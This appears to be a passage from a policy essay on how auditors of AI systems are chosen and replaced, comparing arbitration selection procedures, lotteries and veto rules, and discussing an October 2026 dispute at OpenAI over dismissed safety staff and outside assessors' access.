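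In strike-and-rank, both sides act at the same time. Each strikes (n − 1)/2 of the n names, where n is odd, and ranks the rest. Among the arbitrators that neither side struck, the one with the lowest sum of ranks gets the job, and a lottery breaks ties. If both sides are honest, each gets its middle choice or better, and the result is efficient, meaning that no other arbitrator would be better for both.

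*On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) showed that the two sides may do better by lying. Suppose one side ranks five candidates A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, A, C, D, E. If both are honest, they strike D and E, and a coin toss decides between A and B. If the first side strikes B and E instead while the second stays honest, the first side gets A. But if the second side also lies, striking A and E, they end up with C, although both preferred A and B.

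De Clippel and colleagues proved that no procedure in which both sides act at once can rule out such bad results. They proposed shortlisting instead, where one side names (n + 1)/2 of the n candidates and the other picks one of them. In the example, the first side would offer A, D and E, and the second would choose A. Going first is an advantage, so a coin toss could decide who does, but the side that picks never gets anything worse than its middle choice.

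They tested both procedures on 158 students, who were paired at random in each of 40 rounds and chose among five options worth between nothing and a dollar. Only 26–50% of the students were honest under strike-and-rank, depending on the preferences they were assigned. The table shows how often a pair reached a poor result, meaning one that was inefficient or left someone with less than their middle choice.

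| Preferences of the two sides | Strike-and-rank | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the order of the top two | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the best option, with an obvious compromise | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, with poor results possible even if each side responds optimally to the other | 21% | 10% |

The difference was statistically significant in every row except the third. Experience made strike-and-rank work better when preferences were completely opposed, but not in the other cases. Professionals with more at stake might behave differently from students, but records from New Jersey suggest that real employers also rank strategically. In about a third of 249 comparisons, an employer reversed its ranking of two arbitrators even though neither had handled a case in the meantime.

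For AI audits, it is unclear who should choose the auditor alongside the developer. The auditor cannot take part in its own selection, so a public agency or a consumer group would have to. If the developer wants leniency and the agency wants strictness, the process always selects the auditor in the middle, whom the developer can identify and try to win over in advance. A lottery is better for compulsory audits. Striking or shortlisting would be more useful for choosing a referee to settle disputes during an audit, such as whether a document is too sensitive to share, because the developer and the auditor both have a legitimate interest in who the referee is.

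Short lists make striking even less suitable for choosing auditors. In the three-system example, the capped lottery uses a coin toss to choose between the assignments worth 22 and 21. System 2 has only two eligible auditors, P and Q. If its developer strikes P, system 2 gets Q, and the best remaining assignment is the one worth 22. If the developer strikes Q, system 2 gets P, and the best remaining assignment is the one worth 21. One free veto therefore replaces the coin toss with the developer's choice, which also affects who audits the other two systems. If the agency could also strike a name, system 2 might have no auditor.

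When a system needs d of its n eligible auditors and the developer vetoes v of the n, the lowest possible cap on each remaining auditor's probability of being selected rises from d/n to d/(n − v). For system 2, it rises from one half to 1. Some arbitration providers accept objections only for good cause, the same condition suggested earlier for developers' vetoes.

### Replacing an auditor

Sometimes an objection is justified, or an auditor falls ill or discovers a conflict of interest, and the authority has to find a replacement. If developers can trigger this at will, they can keep refusing until they get the auditor they want. Suppose n auditors are eligible, one is lenient, and each auditor that the developer refuses leaves the list. With up to k refusals, the chance of getting the lenient one is

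(k + 1)/n

With five auditors, the chance of getting the lenient one is 20% if no refusals are allowed, 40% with one and 60% with two. After four refusals, only the lenient auditor is left.

A developer that has drawn a strict auditor has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the lenient one next. If a lenient report is worth $100 million to the developer, refusing the strict auditor has an expected value of $25 million. A delay can easily cost a large developer more than that, but only if the release has to wait for the audit. The authority should therefore pause the release timeline during a dispute, and keep the original auditor unless someone other than the developer finds the objection justified.

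Replacements should be chosen by a rule that nobody can influence after the first draw. Drawing a complete reserve order from the same random number is fast, but if the order is public, a developer can see whether the next auditor is more lenient before deciding whether to object. A new draw from a later beacon number keeps the successor unknown, but the new auditor may not have staff available.

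An unassigned auditor cannot always replace another. In the assignment worth 22, P audits system 1, Q audits system 2 and R audits system 3, which leaves S free. S is eligible only for system 3, so S could replace R but not P or Q.

| Auditor that withdraws | Best full assignment of the others | Total fit | Systems with a new auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | R to system 1, Q to system 2, S to system 3 | 15 | 1 and 3 |
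| Q | R to system 1, P to system 2, S to system 3 | 16 | All three |
| R | P to system 1, Q to system 2, S to system 3 | 19 | 3 |

If Q leaves halfway through, covering every system at once would mean interrupting both of the other audits. It would be better for system 2 to wait until P has finished with system 1. An authority could prevent such delays by paying a few auditors in the scarcest specialties to keep a team in reserve.

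Auditors could also misuse withdrawal, for instance by dropping out whenever they draw a developer with a reputation for being difficult. They should commit their staff before the draw and sit out the next round if they leave without a good reason.

A departing auditor should hand its notes and preliminary findings to its successor and to the authority. Otherwise, a developer could suppress a damaging finding by making the audit so unpleasant that the auditor resigns. A developer could also create a conflict of interest by offering a job to one of the auditor's staff. In that case, only that person should leave the audit, and the developer should pay for the disruption.

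### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that obstruction can be hard to prove. The company had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside investigator. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three published a letter on 8 October warning that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting other auditors.

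Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes him as saying he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

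OpenAI said that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found more than the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations.

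The public evidence does not establish which account is accurate. If OpenAI's is, employees who dealt with an auditor broke information-handling rules that the company alone wrote and enforced. If the former employees' is, the company punished people for helping an auditor. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an auditor's questions, and the auditor would have no way of knowing what they had left out.

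On 16 November, despite fears that it would drop METR, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would get source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needed.

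NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access was narrower than the "employee level" Altman had promised. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but also thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

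### Access duties that come with the assignment

OpenAI chose these assessors and agreed terms with each. A lottery would change only how assessors are chosen. If the selected auditor still had to negotiate its access, the developer could offer better terms to a friendly auditor than to a strict one.

Fixing the access duties for each assurance level before the draw would prevent this and keep a developer from vetoing auditors by refusing them access. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so an auditor without that access cannot do its job. The duties would cover the systems, records and computing power the developer must provide, and how quickly it must answer requests. Refused requests would go to the referee, and the published report would list what the auditor could not see.

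Employees need protection too. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which auditors can report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The developer's staff should be able to use the same channel. Written rules would state what employees may tell an auditor, and an outside body would review any dismissal connected with those conversations. A company could still dismiss someone who leaked secrets to a competitor, but it would have to show that body the evidence.

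Developers have good reasons to restrict some conversations, for example about security arrangements or legal advice. But if the developer decides who may speak to the auditor, it can leave out the people who know about a problem. The auditor could instead choose whom to interview, asking for some employees by name and picking others at random from the teams that worked on the system. An employee who wanted to report something would then stand out less, because many others would be interviewed too.
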